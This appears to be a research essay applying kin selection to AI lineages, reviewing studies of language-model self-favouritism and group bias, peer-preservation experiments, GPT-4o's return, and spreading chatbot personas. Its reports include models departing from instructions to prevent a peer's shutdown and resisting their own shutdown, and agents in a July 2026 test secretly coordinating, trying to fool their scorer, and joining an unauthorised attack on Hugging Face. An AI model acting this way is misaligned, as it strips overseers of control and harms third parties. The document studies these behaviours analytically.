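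Let *B* be the reward in normal times, as a fraction of what a self-directed instance would otherwise earn. An aligned instance then ends up with 1 − *c* + *sB* on average, and a self-directed one with 1 + (1 − *s*)*B*. The difference is (2*s* − 1)*B* − *c*. If one writes *r* for 2*s* − 1, alignment pays even in normal times when

*rB* ≥ *c*

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human targeting in place of relatedness. If serving people costs a tenth of an instance's resources and people are 90% accurate, *r* is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 0.125. If they are 60% accurate, *r* is 0.2 and the reward must be at least 0.5. When the condition holds and people do better than chance, selection favours a lineage in which every instance serves people.

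The model resembles kin selection in more than its notation. Here *r* measures how much more likely an aligned instance is than a self-directed one to get something from people. As among relatives, help spreads because its benefits go disproportionately to those who give it. But while a sister may carry the same gene for helping, people only respond to the AI's disposition and don't carry it themselves, so the process is closer to trade between partners than to kin selection.

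*B* is also what people give back, and the condition does not include the service's benefit to them. A service might make humanity larger, richer and better able to support AI, but that would benefit every AI lineage, including those that contributed nothing. Lo and Zhao relate this to Taylor's work on neighbours who compete with those they help. Selection favours helping people only to the extent that people reward the particular lineage that helped them.

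Even without rewards in normal times, helping people can serve as insurance. If *B* is 0, an aligned instance has fewer copies in normal generations but a better chance of restoration after a shock. Lo and Zhao calculate the share of aligned instances at which the lineage grows fastest:

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*/*r*)

Here *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. A negative result means no instance should be aligned, and a result above 1 means all should be. The first term is the value of the insurance. The other terms reduce it because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake and a lineage that can repair itself needs less insurance.

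Suppose that shocks occur in 2% of generations and alignment lowers fitness by 10%. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the best aligned share is 0.02/0.10, or 20%, so the lineage again does best with a mixture. If people's targeting is 95% accurate, the best share drops to 15%. At 85.5% accuracy it reaches zero, even though the lineage still cannot repair itself. With perfect targeting, it reaches zero once the lineage's capacity for self-repair is about a fifth of people's, and beyond that point better targeting cannot bring alignment back.

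### Insurance from people or from copies

Lo and Zhao also let lineages spend resources on their own capacity for restoration. They do not specify how, but instances could, for example, keep backups of one another and restart those that fail. Selection would then favor either a disposition to help people or a disposition to help copies.

The fastest-growing lineage spends on whichever gives more protection for the same resources, serving people or self-repair. Serving people gives *r*/*c* units of protection per unit of resources, where one unit of protection is what people provide when they restore an instance. This ratio is 9 when accuracy is 95% and serving people takes 10% of an instance's resources. Suppose shocks occur in 5% of generations. If self-repair gives slightly less than 9 units, the fastest-growing lineage has 45% of its instances serving people, which uses 4.5% of its resources.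 If self-repair gives slightly more than 9, the lineage does best to spend the same 4.5% on itself and nothing on people, so a small improvement in self-repair technology can end the help entirely.

Population growth alone can have a similar effect. If people can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance's chance of being restored falls as the AI population grows. Any ability the lineages have to repair themselves then matters more, and if AIs can keep multiplying without human help, their incentive to help people eventually disappears.

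People may also stop targeting. Checking how AIs behave takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit. In the model, human habits are heritable, so when everyone shares the benefits equally, people who target die out. Such habits more plausibly change through imitation and law, which could work faster and in either direction, but free riding would still be a problem.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that people could breed a helpful disposition into AIs and then leave it alone. Boudry's comparison with dogs assumes that the breeders stay in charge. Suppose instead that people stop distinguishing between aligned and self-directed instances, that alignment reduces reproductive success by 5% per AI generation, and that a human generation spans 50 AI generations. If shocks are rare, the size of fully aligned lineages relative to self-directed ones typically falls to about 8% of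 its starting value within one human generation.

Selection may also favour some help to people, but not enough to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters for lineages that cannot restore themselves and receive no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them, but enough to meet their condition for sustaining the population in only 2.4%. A reward of 0.2 in normal times raised the second figure to 36%. These percentages are not forecasts, because Lo and Zhao chose the parameter ranges for illustration and nobody has measured how often shocks of this kind occur.

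### Copies that act as one

The calculations above assume that the instances of a lineage choose independently. Shulman and Hanson expected copies to be unusually good at acting together. An appendix to Lo and Zhao's paper covers the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation.

Such a lineage cannot hedge, so apart from exact ties it does best to be always aligned or never aligned. If shocks occur in 2% of generations, there are on average 49 normal generations per shock. A fully aligned lineage grows 10% more slowly than a self-directed one in each normal generation, so over those 49 it falls behind by a factor of about 175. Alignment is the better strategy only if people's preference for aligned instances makes up for this gap in a single shock.

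| With shocks in 2% of generations and a cost of 10% | Instances choose independently | Instances act as one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting accuracy needed, if the lineage cannot restore itself | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| Capacity for self-repair at which help ends, relative to people's, with perfect targeting | 20% | 0.6% |
| Share of instances that serve people, with perfect targeting and no self-repair | 20% | 100% |

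Lo and Zhao conclude that coordination makes alignment harder to sustain, and with these numbers alignment becomes very fragile. However, the last row shows that a coordinated lineage that does serve people serves them with all its instances.

In the game with the 80 to 20 rewards, a lineage whose copies all acted as one would die out the first time they took the wrong action, which would happen after five generations on average at best. Shared risk can therefore favour copies that behave differently, even when they have the same weights. This is a problem for the idea of a superorganism, because the uniformity that makes copies easy to coordinate also exposes them all to the same mistake.

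## Experiments on whether language models favour copies of themselves

Kin selection is one of at least five possible explanations for why a language model might give a copy of itself a higher score, a larger share of points, or protection from being switched off. Each explanation makes a different prediction about who else the model would treat this way.

Training might have rewarded models for helping their copies, through credit assignment or the choice of checkpoints. The habit would then be triggered by whatever cue distinguished copies during training, and models trained without partners should not have it.

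The model might instead imitate the loyalty in human writing and side with anyone the prompt describes as a member of its own group. Developers also train models to avoid causing harm, so a model might spare a copy for the same reason it would spare a stranger.

Familiarity could produce a similar bias. A language model assigns high probability to text like its own. If it gives more predictable text higher ratings, it will favour its own writing without recognising it. A model might also cooperate with a copy out of self-interest, reasoning that the copy will make the same choice.

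| Explanation | Who else would benefit | Where the favour should disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training rewarded help to copies | Anyone who shows the cue that marked copies in training | In models trained without partners |
| Imitation of human loyalty | Anyone the prompt places in the same group, including people | When nothing suggests that there are groups |
| Reluctance to cause harm | Anyone who might suffer, including rivals | When nobody can suffer, as in a choice between two adverts |
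| Preference for familiar text | Anyone who writes in a similar style | When there is no text to judge |
| Expecting a copy to choose alike | Any agent that reasons in the same way | When the other agent has no choice to make |

### Preference for their own writing

Developers often use language models to score other models' answers, so the scores would be distorted if models favoured their own answers. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on summaries. According to Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, the models could tell their own text from text by people or other models. After fine-tuning, models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly, even where people would have rated the texts about equally.

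Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) object in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that this evidence for favouritism based on recognition is only correlational. A model may write in a certain style because it considers that style good, as a person might imitate an admired author. It would then be favouring the style rather than itself.

Another experiment can distinguish a model's preference for its own text from a preference for AI text in general. For *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Laurito and colleagues collected descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had one description by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's description, seeing each pair in both orders. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human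 judges chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favoured its own text more than it favoured other models' text. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and the other four models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. For papers, the gap was about one percentage point in favour of other models' text, and for films it was about five points in favour of their own. Across all three sets, the gap was 1.9 points in favour of their own text, with a margin of error that includes zero. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a gap of five points, but it could easily have missed one of two or three.

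Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the company has a business interest in whether models share the same taste. However, all the numbers come from the original researchers' public data. A more important limitation is that the five models date from 2024 or earlier.

A preference that all models share does not help one model's lineage over another's. It could still give AI-written products an advantage over human-written ones, and Laurito and colleagues worried about this. In this narrow sense, their result supports Hendrycks's expectation that AIs will favour one another over people, although the models gave up nothing by choosing those texts.

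Some other experiments have found that models favour their own text or text from their family. In a 2024 experiment, four models answered questions after reading two passages, one from a search engine and one written by a language model. Żatuchin calculates that their bias towards the model-written passage was about 15 points stronger if they had written it themselves, but it was almost as strong if a model from the same family had written it. A model's own passage also repeats what the model already believes, so the models may have favoured it because they agreed with it rather than because they wrote it.

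According to Żatuchin's review, two studies in which language models acted as judges but never scored their own text found that the judges favoured models from the same family by 3 to 12 points. Another study compared 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers, and nine favoured the other model's.

Familiarity explains part of the preference where it occurs. Judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. When researchers rewrote both answers in the same style, the judges' preference for their own fell by a third to a half. But style cannot be the whole explanation, because another study found that merely labelling an answer as the judge's own changed its score.

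### What a name can do

Lehr and colleagues studied the effect of names directly, in 72 experiments with eight models. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked it to write one of them after each word in a list of positive and negative words. In the public chat interfaces, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with positive words and their rivals' names with negative ones in 87% to 98% of cases.

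The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, and the preference vanished. The model favoured its own name in 51% of cases against Claude and 53% against Gemini, where chance would give 50%. The results probably differed because the chat version starts with a system prompt (instructions that users do not normally see) that includes the model's name. The other version had no such prompt and could not reliably identify itself. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

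Adding one line that identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT raised the figures to 91% and 94%. When the line falsely identified it as Claude or Gemini, GPT-4o favoured that name in more than 99% of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash reacted less strongly, but its preference for its own name over Claude's fell from 90% to 12% when the prompt identified it as Claude. Models even came to favour "Kingo", an AI the researchers had invented, after reading that they were Kingo. No model could have been familiar with that name or learned to associate it with good things.

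The name also affected decisions. GPT-4o rated candidates for a marketing job, whose profiles differed in which AI model they had praised, on a seven-point scale. Under its true name, it gave 5.17 to the candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who had praised Gemini. When its prompt said that it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. These differences are small, but models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered security software and medical chatbots.

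Two instances of GPT-4o with identical weights can therefore favour rival companies because of one line of text. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. This is weak evidence, since a model can also play a character who is unaware of being biased. More convincingly, models that were not given a name still matched words such as "me" with good words. The models seem to favour whatever they take "me" to be, and they take their name from the prompt.

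These experiments identify the cue but not where the preference comes from. False cues also mislead long-tailed tits, although their helping probably evolved through kin selection. The system prompt normally gives a model's true name, so a disposition to favour one's own lineage could rely on that name in the same way. Testing this requires checking whether the models respond to labels unrelated to lineage.

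### Games against a supposed copy

A model gives up nothing in a word association test, but in a game it may have to give up points. Long and Teplica used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, both players receive ten points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. A player who contributes one point gets back 0.8, so it loses 0.2 points (c) and the other player gains 0.8 (b). By Hamilton's rule, a player should contribute if its relatedness to the other exceeds c/b, which is a quarter, and a player that valued a copy's points as much as its own should contribute everything.

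The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to put collective welfare first, told it to maximise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

Average contributions changed by up to about four points when models believed they were playing themselves, but the direction depended on their instructions. When GPT-4o and its opponent were both told to maximise their own payoffs, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more if it believed the opponent was a copy of itself. When told to put collective welfare first, it contributed 2.3 points less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 mostly showed the same pattern, and Llama 4 was less consistent. The differences were half a point or less when neither player had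 either instruction.

The increase could mean that the models counted a copy's payoff as their own, or that they expected a copy to match their contribution. Neither possibility explains why a model with cooperative instructions would give a copy less. Long and Teplica suspect that such models became wary of being exploited by an opponent as capable as themselves, but they say they do not know, because the models rarely mentioned playing against themselves.

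Some of the effect may have come from the wording of the prompts. In this experiment, they repeated the rules and the opponent's name in every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repetition, once counting "the SEVENTH reminder". In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and no longer asked for reasons. The largest difference fell to 1.3 points, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave less to a supposed copy.

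Only the third experiment used real copies. Four instances of one model played together, and each was told either that the others were copies of itself or only that they were AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing copies, although this information had made it contribute slightly less in the two-player games. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Every player was a copy, so the experiment measures the effect of telling a model that the others are copies, not the effect of their being copies.

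Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the idea that a model cooperates because it expects a similar agent to choose as it does. Nine models played one round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores of 60% to 80%.

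Self-interest can explain this. Let *s* be the chance that the other player will switch from defecting to cooperating if the model does. By switching, the model loses *c* and gains *b* with probability *s*, so switching pays if

*sb* > *c*

This is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. In Kundu and colleagues' game, the threshold is one half. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because the model's choice doesn't cause the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini seems to have rejected the reasoning, since it treated the other player as independent and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, but never cooperated at 100%.

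The models' written reasoning fits the self-interested explanation. In all the conditions, they often justified their choices by their own payoff. At high similarity, they argued in up to 96% of the texts that similar players would reach the same decision, and they rarely showed concern for the joint result. Long and Teplica warn that such texts are not a reliable guide to what produced a decision. But other evidence also fits the self-interested explanation. Za, Panos and Cuheln, whom Kundu and colleagues cite, found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other to reason alike, not on whether the two are the same model.

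Cooperation between copies in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore poor evidence that a model is disposed to help copies. The model might cooperate with a copy for its own benefit and still give nothing to a copy that had no choice to make.

Some models also responded to meaningless scores. Gemini and Claude cooperated more at higher scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated in about 25% of games and Gemma in about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after reading only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. This looks more like a reaction to the word "similarity" than a calculation.

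### True, false and meaningless labels

Experiments with groups show more clearly whether models respond to labels or to real similarity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer each, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases when there were no groups, 16.7% when the seven belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another group.

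Groups could consist of AIs and humans, of different model families, or simply of "Group Blue" and "Group Green".

| Kind of group | Followed its own group's wrong answer | Followed the other group's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Models trusted their own family no more than they trusted Group Blue, and the increase in trust for the family was not statistically significant. The colour labels also had the largest effect on how far models rejected the other group's answers. Models may slightly prefer AIs to people, but a group of humans lowered conformity by too little to be significant. When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, most of these effects were no longer statistically significant.

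People in a similar experiment reacted much more strongly. They followed an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from the other group. The models showed a weaker version of this pattern, as one would expect if they had learned it from human writing.

The seven answers were part of the prompt, so no real family resemblance could affect the result. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation in groups of 9 to 25 agents that ran on three to five families of open-weight models. In one game they had to elect a leader by at least three-quarters of the votes, and in another they voted to remove members one at a time. In every round each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeded or failed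 together, so an agent gained nothing by siding with its own family.

The researchers ran 50 games for each set-up and measured how closely the factions that formed matched the model families, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

| What the agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
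| Shuffled, false family names | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

In the last row, the score measures the match with the false names. The match with the true families was much lower, and significant only in some nine-agent groups, where the shuffle had to give every member of one family the same false name. Factions also formed when the researchers used colours instead of family names, and the match with the colours reached 0.95 in the game of removing members.

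These agents could have formed groups by familiarity. Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability that each agent's model assigned to the other agents' messages, and it was slightly higher for messages from the model's own family in all conditions, including the one without labels. But without labels the agents formed no factions, so either this resemblance was too weak to matter or the agents did not use it.

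The labels also made the groups less effective. On average, groups with family labels needed 30% more rounds and produced 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the names of the underlying models from agents that work together. All five families were fairly small open-weight models, so larger commercial models might behave differently.

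In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents would give up anything for their group, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight instances of one model formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then had each agent make separate one-off decisions, with some of the information hidden or changed.

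When the agents could not keep any points for themselves, the group name alone had a large effect. The twelve models that reacted to it most gave their own group several more points out of ten than the other group. When the agents could also keep points, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Experiments in which agents give up nothing by being generous therefore overstate how much a model will do for its group.

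The history the agents had seen over the ten rounds mattered more, adding between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents also favoured strangers with their group's name. In further tests, Chen replaced the history with a script. If everyone in the script had shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. If the agent's own group had favoured the other group, the agent did too, in all 15 models. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 more capable models gave more to the outsider.

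All eight agents ran the same model, so each was as closely related to the other group as to its own, and a rule based on true kinship would have treated them all alike. The agents instead discriminated between copies based on a label and what they had seen. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe, use the label to extend it to strangers, and let an individual's record override it.

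Some of the newest models, however, nearly always divided the points equally. GPT-6 Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same. But when the script showed groups that favoured themselves, GPT-6 Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other, and Sonnet 5.5 gave it 5.7 more. Opus 5.5 gave it only 0.8 more, although it readily copied a group that favoured outsiders. A model that splits points equally in one experiment may therefore still favour its own group in another. Chen also found that the size of the effects depended on the prompt's wording, especially in the weaker models.

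### Sparing another model

In the experiments described so far, the models decided about points, votes or ratings. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would depart from its instructions in order to keep another AI from being shut down. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in some cases. They had received no instruction to protect the other AI, only information about their past interactions with it.

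The models sometimes protected uncooperative peers, but they protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99%. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present. A disposition to help kin could lead models to protect other AIs, but so could a general reluctance to let anyone come to harm, or a habit of repaying help. Comparing how models treat an AI with how they treat someone who is clearly not kin would separate these explanations.

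An independent replication first repeated part of the original experiment with five of the eight models. In most scenarios, the models again protected a peer more when it had a stronger record of cooperation. The rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were within ten percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The replication then kept the record the same but replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. The four models tested this way did not protect the AI significantly more than the human.

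Kin selection gives no reason for a model to protect a human colleague as readily as another AI. Reciprocity explains why a colleague's record of cooperation matters, and general concern explains why even uncooperative peers and humans receive some protection. Imitation of human loyalty would also fit, because people stand up for colleagues who have treated them well. Self-interested reasoning that similar agents will make similar choices doesn't fit, because the model was deciding what happened to its colleague, not playing a game with it.

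Some models, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, openly declined tasks that would have led to a peer's shutdown, because they considered it unethical. This also resembles reluctance to cause harm more than loyalty to a lineage.

The replication had too few trials to rule out a small difference, and its human comparison used only one of the original experiment's ways of telling models about their peers. It also compared humans with AIs in general, so a model might still do more for an exact copy than for a human or another AI. Still, the results make it less likely that today's models have a strong, general loyalty to other AIs.

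The replicators also tested one small open-weight model, Olmo 3 7B, after each of three successive stages of post-training. The overall rate of such behaviour hardly changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. It would probably have risen if the later stages had rewarded loyalty to peers. But results from one small model are weak evidence about larger ones, and the replicators could not test the model before the first stage because it could not yet use the tools that the tasks required.

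### Separating relatedness, label and history

No published experiment seems to have independently varied a partner's true relatedness, label and record. Del Giudice and colleagues varied the agents' true families and labels, but the agents had no shared past. Chen varied the labels and the history, but all the agents were copies. The replication of Potter and colleagues' work varied the record and compared AIs with humans, but not copies with other models.

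The recipient in a full experiment could be an exact copy, a fine-tuned version of the same model, or another company's model of similar ability. The prompt would describe the recipient as a copy, as another company's model, or not at all. The recipient's record would be cooperative, uncooperative or absent. This gives 27 combinations, and the researchers would have to test each with several wordings because wording had a large effect in the games.

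The model would decide whether to give up one point so that the recipient gained several. The recipient would make no decision and could not repay the gift, so neither the hope of a return nor the expectation that a copy will make the same choice could explain giving. Every recipient would also need the same goal, so that shared goals could not explain a preference for copies.

The researchers could measure how highly the model valued each recipient by raising the gain until the model agreed to help. Suppose that a model gave up one point to help a supposed copy only if the copy gained more than 2 points, but required a gain of more than 5 to help a supposed rival. It would be acting as if its relatedness to the copy were 1/2 and its relatedness to the rival 1/5. If the recipient's true identity did not affect these values, the whole gap of 0.3 would be due to the label.

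True relatedness could matter only if the model could detect it, most likely from the recipient's writing. The design should let the recipient send a message, and in half the trials another model should rewrite it in a neutral style. If a preference for real copies disappeared after the rewriting, the model would have been responding to style, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

Two more groups of recipients would help to separate the remaining explanations. If a model gave as much to a member of "Group Blue" as to a supposed copy, this would look like general group loyalty. If it gave as much to people as to AIs, this would look like general concern. If it gave more to a supposed copy than to anyone else, whatever the recipients' records, this would come closest to explicit identification.

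Even this result would not show where the disposition came from. To find out whether training can produce it, researchers would still have to compare models trained in uniform groups with models trained in mixed ones.

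## Model families and copied agents in use

Models in public use already have relatives, and many of their family trees are recorded. On Hugging Face, an online platform, anyone can download a model's weights, change them and upload the result. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and studied how traits change from a parent model to the models derived from it.

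### Family trees on Hugging Face

Researchers traced descent through labels. A developer who uploads a modified model can name the model it started from, and following these labels back leads to a base model. One language model from IBM has 146 descendants, 18 of them direct children. Five of the children are fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 are quantised, which means they store the weights less precisely so that they can run on smaller computers. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

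The labels depend on what developers choose to declare, and they don't cover every kind of descent. A student model trained on a teacher's outputs, for example, would normally have no label linking it to the teacher.

Laufer and colleagues compared the short descriptions stored with the models, not the models' weights. Each description lists things like the model's task, languages and licence, and they treated this text as the model's DNA. Members of the same family had much more similar descriptions than random pairs, which are also the right baseline for relatedness.

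On Hugging Face, however, fine-tuned siblings were on average more alike than parent and child, which is not the usual biological pattern. If every child changed a tenth of its traits at random, it would match its parent in 90% of traits and a sibling in only about 81%. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child if many children change in the same way. Suppose seven in ten children of a multilingual model list only English and the rest keep all of its languages. A child then has the same languages as its parent in 30% of cases, but two siblings match in 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

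The changes mostly ran in one direction. Descendants tended to list fewer languages and to move towards English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'. Licences changed in 15% of cases, usually from restrictive to permissive, and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. Permissive licences can therefore spread through a family even if models with them leave no more descendants than the others. In the full Price equation, this effect belongs to the term for differences between parents and offspring, not to the selection term.

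Some models also have far more descendants than others, but the family trees don't show why. Developers may have chosen a model for its abilities, its licence or its maker's reputation, and they rarely build new models from quantised versions, however good those versions are.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that later work could explore whether family ties predict altruism and competition. Their example of altruism is a company that releases its model's weights for others to use, but there the helper is the company, and its own model gains descendants. Nothing in the family trees shows one model giving something up for another. A stored description is also a poor guide to behaviour, since a fine-tuned model can keep nearly all of its parent's weights but have a completely different description. To find out whether favouritism runs in families, researchers would have to run the laboratory tests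 of self-preference on the members of a tree and compare the results with those of unrelated models.

### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, estimates that users had started almost 16 billion conversations with it since the beginning of April. The estimate is rough because it assumes one new conversation per user per day, but it gives an idea of how many instances a single weights file can have.

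Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). They protested its removal, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models and preferred GPT-4o's manner.

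After a six-month reprieve, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model would remain available through the API, although VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* had reported that one chat-only version would be removed from the API too.

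The replicating unit was the weights file, from which OpenAI started new instances. Many users suspected that the restored model was a weaker version. OpenAI brought the model back because it appealed to users. Judged by its effects, this appeal was a lineage-favouring disposition, because each instance that charmed a user made OpenAI slightly more likely to run more copies later. But an instance gave up nothing by being charming, so c was zero and Hamilton's rule was easy to satisfy. The charm would have had the same effect if no instance had cared about any other.

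The return resembles the human restoration in Lo and Zhao's theory, except that users were rewarding a pleasant manner instead of a costly service. It is also a single event, and a few thousand different complaints or a different decision by one company could have changed the outcome.

Lopez suspects that the campaign's success may not have been pure luck for GPT-4o, and warns that future models will know such tactics can work. But users' attachment to GPT-4o is enough to explain the protests, whether or not the model encouraged some of them.

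### Personas that travel as text

Some users carried a chatbot's personality from one model to another. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for people who believed their AI had "awakened". Such reports became common in April 2025, and nearly all began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. The personas talked at length about consciousness and spirals, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas.

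Users spread these personas in two ways. "Seeds" are short prompts that bring out a persona of this general kind. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half of them worked. "Spores" are longer records that define one particular persona, so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. The chatbot itself often suggested transferring the persona.

Spores, texts that can carry a persona from one model to another, make it matter whether the replicating unit is the weights or the text. If OpenAI deleted every copy of GPT-4o's weights, a user could still paste a persona's description into a rival's model and continue with something similar. If the unit is the weights, the persona is unrelated to its earlier version after the move, while two completely different characters on GPT-4o are identical copies. If the unit is the defining text, the reverse is true.

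Lopez regards the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it runs on. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay that applies the biology of parasites to the same cases, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. Like a virus, the pattern cannot act by itself. A persona might sincerely want to live in peace with people while the text that produces it spreads by exploiting them, so the personas' stated wishes don't indicate which texts will spread.

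The personas often seem to care about others like themselves. They write seeds, greet one another as fellow self-aware beings and campaign for AI rights. But Lopez could find only personas whose users posted about them. A user whose seed produces a quiet persona with no interest in other AIs has little reason to post about it, so an observer on Reddit would mostly see the outspoken ones, even if they were a small minority.

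People also did the copying, for their own reasons. One commenter on Lopez's post argued that someone who believes a sentient being is in trouble will post strange texts on its behalf, and that this is misguided altruism, not infection. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't settle whether the persona acts as a parasite, and that the AI had also inflated many users' sense of importance. On either account, the texts spread because they appealed to people. A persona's devotion to its fellow AIs may have been part of that appeal. If so, a show of concern for kin could spread without helping any kin.

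*Persona Parasitology* predicted that texts that depend on a long private relationship with a user would become less harmful, because they need the user to keep functioning, while texts that only need to be posted could do more damage and still spread. It expected distinct strains to appear within about a year and would count continued uniformity in late 2026 as evidence against the theory. It also acknowledged that users can freely combine pieces of different texts, so a strain may never be as stable as a biological lineage.

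### Lineages in storage

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly only because it still had the model. Some developers now promise to keep the weights of models they retire. In 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

Such promises make extinction reversible. Unlike an animal lineage with no living members, an AI model with no running instances can be run again as long as someone has the file. Dormant seeds in the soil are the nearest biological equivalent. In the lineage models of Brennan and colleagues, a shared mistake can end a lineage permanently, but an AI lineage could restart from a stored file.

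Storing a retired model, however, does not give its lineage much fitness. If there is a 1% chance that someone will one day run 1,000 instances of it, the expected number of instances is ten, but the most likely number is zero. Storage does not commit anyone to running the model, and as with GPT-4o, the outcome depends on whether people want it back.

### Agents that helped one another

The clearest case of copies helping each other in a working system occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, the platform that hosts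 the model families described above.

METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Some of the tasks in the test were impossible by mistake, and many agents were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them.

Agents often helped others without benefiting themselves. Some passed on their notes as their own runs were ending. Others volunteered for trials that would probably ruin their chances of completing their own task and could only provide information for other agents. One agent reasoned that it would never see the result of its effort, but that the effort would be altruistic. Explicit trades were rare, and METR did not notice agents trying to free-ride on others' work.

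The sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because organisers among the agents looked for volunteers who had little time left or believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its trial would raise the chance of each of 200 others by one percentage point. It gives up 0.02 expected passes and creates 2, so Hamilton's rule would favour the trial at any relatedness above 0.01. Even a weak motive would be enough when the helper has so little to lose. Other agents also pressed reluctant volunteers to go through with it.

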